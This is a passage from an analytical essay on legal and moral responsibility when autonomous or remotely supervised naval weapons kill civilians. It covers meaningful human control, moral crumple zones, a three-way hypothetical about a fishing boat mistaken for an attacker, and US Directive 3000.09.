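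This proposal is probably the most useful of the replies for victims' families, because they would not have to prove what anyone was thinking. It could also encourage a navy to buy safer boats, if the payments were large enough. But it does not hold any individual responsible, as Sparrow requires, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. No treaty has created such a duty to pay, and the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva are unlikely to accept one soon.

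Together, the replies leave a smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow describes. It covers only deaths caused by a well-tested weapon that honest people used carefully in suitable waters. For most other deaths, somebody took a risk, and the harder task is proving who knew about it.

### Meaningful human control and the nominal operator

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013 and that requires more than having a person press a button. In September 2025, 42 states called for it in a joint statement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another, while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American phrase about appropriate judgement leaves the most room for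 people to exercise that judgement before launch, though all these terms are vague enough to cover very different weapons.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea precise by setting two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, if the boat's commander would hold fire on seeing nets and no weapons, the boat should hold fire too. Second, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

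By this account, a person can press the button and still lack meaningful control. A supervisor who sees only the label "hostile" cannot take the fishing nets into account. A commander who sets strict limits for a boat that is out of contact may have more control over it than that supervisor has over ten connected boats, if the limits keep it away from fishermen. The argument about keeping a human in the loop often overlooks this difference between involvement and control.

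In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares an operator in that position to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, much of the early blame went to the operators, although an indicator light had led them to think a valve was closed when it was open. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed.

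These are case histories, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. The 2024 Reaper crash in Africa partly fits the pattern, because investigators blamed the pilot although safer controls would probably have prevented the crash. But that pilot had real control and had skipped a checklist step. Uruzgan is a counterexample, since officers were reprimanded and the drone crew was not punished.

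The responsibility gap and the crumple zone are different dangers, but one strike could lead to both. Criminal courts might find nobody guilty, while the service quietly ends the career of the person who approved the shot.

### One fishing boat, three ways to sink it

Suppose a fishing boat with four people aboard approaches a naval anchorage at dusk, changing course several times to follow fish. In each version of this case, a person or a machine misidentifies the boat as an attacker, and all four people die.

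| | Reaper crew | One supervisor, ten boats | Boat that has lost its link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who identified it | Pilot and sensor operator, with analysts | Software, with a quick check by the supervisor | Software |
| Who authorised the attack | A commander; the pilot could hold fire | Supervisor | Nobody for this target; a commander sent the boat |
| Who fired | Pilot, with the sensor operator guiding the missile | Software, after approval | Software |
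| What they could know | Hours of video and the analysts' doubts | A label and a brief look | Test results and local boat traffic, before launch |
| Who is most likely to be liable | Anyone who ignored a warning, and the state | Whoever set the workload, and the state | The commander if the boat had permission to fire alone; otherwise perhaps only the state |

With the Reaper, the people who made the mistake could have corrected it. Suppose an analyst reported nets on the deck and the pilot did not pass this on. The pilot did not mean to kill fishermen, so a war crime is unlikely, but a court-martial could consider dereliction of duty. The commander would answer for approving the strike without asking an obvious question. The sensor operator, who could still have steered the missile away by moving the laser, would be at fault only if the nets had become recognisable in time. If everyone had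 checked carefully and the boat did look like an attacker, perhaps no individual was at fault, and lawyers would disagree about whether the state had broken any rule.

Nobody could expect a conscientious supervisor of ten boats to avoid wrong approvals by trying harder, even though the person who approved the shot looks like the obvious one to blame. In the illustrative figures used earlier, the supervisor received 60 alerts an hour, had 42 seconds for each, and made 2.1 wrong approvals an hour, or about 17 in an eight-hour shift. Even if the real rate were a hundred times lower, the supervisor would approve a wrong shot about once every six shifts.

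The officer who gave one person ten boats could have expected it, if the test results had reached them. The duty to take feasible precautions would then be a reason to assign fewer boats to each supervisor or make the boats wait for a proper check. An officer who knew the figures and changed nothing would have knowingly risked civilian lives, which is close to the recklessness that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted. The International Criminal Court's stricter test of intent would be much harder to meet. Command responsibility in its legal sense would not apply, because the supervisor committed no crime.

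Under Directive 3000.09, these ten boats would count as semi-autonomous because a person selects every target. They would need testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgement, but not approval from the three senior officials. The policy therefore reserves its heaviest scrutiny for weapons that can strike without an operator's approval, although an approval that takes 42 seconds may add very little.

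Responsibility for a strike by a boat that has lost its link depends largely on what the boat was permitted to do. If its commander had approved a setting that let it go on choosing targets alone, the commander made the decision to attack at launch, and should have asked whether fishermen used those waters and whether the boat could recognise them. The commander had also given up the ability to call off the attack, although a safer setting was clearly feasible, since boats on the James River had stopped when they lost contact. If the commander knew that fishing boats came through every evening, the case for recklessness would be stronger than against anyone on the Reaper crew.

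Now suppose that the boat was meant to hold fire without a link, had passed thorough tests, and fired because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. The commander acted properly, and no supervisor was there to object. If the developer was careful too, a responsibility gap remains. The state might argue that it broke no rule because its people took every feasible precaution. Under Crootof's proposal, it would have to pay anyway, and the families would at least not have to identify a guilty programmer.

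### Steering without selecting the target

In all these versions, the result depends on who selected the target and hardly on who steered. The fishermen would be in the same danger if each of the ten boats had a human helmsman but one supervisor still had to approve 60 alerts an hour. The case would be much closer to the Reaper's if software steered a single boat while a trained person spent two hours studying the vessel in front of it, because that person would have time to notice the nets.

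Automatic steering can also kill people, for example when a boat runs over a swimmer or rams a ferry. Those deaths are accidents, and they raise questions about maintenance, testing and navigation rules that courts already handle in cases involving ordinary ships. Nobody has to decide whether the swimmer was a lawful target, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to an unarmed boat.

Boats packed with explosives are harder to classify, because steering them also guides the weapon. Directive 3000.09 counts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when its seeker switches on. The same test would work for exploding boats. A boat that steers itself into a warship chosen by an officer could pass in an otherwise empty bay. In a busy harbour, it might turn towards a fishing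 boat after the link drops. The officer chose only the warship, so investigators would have to examine the decision to launch a weapon that might not distinguish a warship from a fishing boat.
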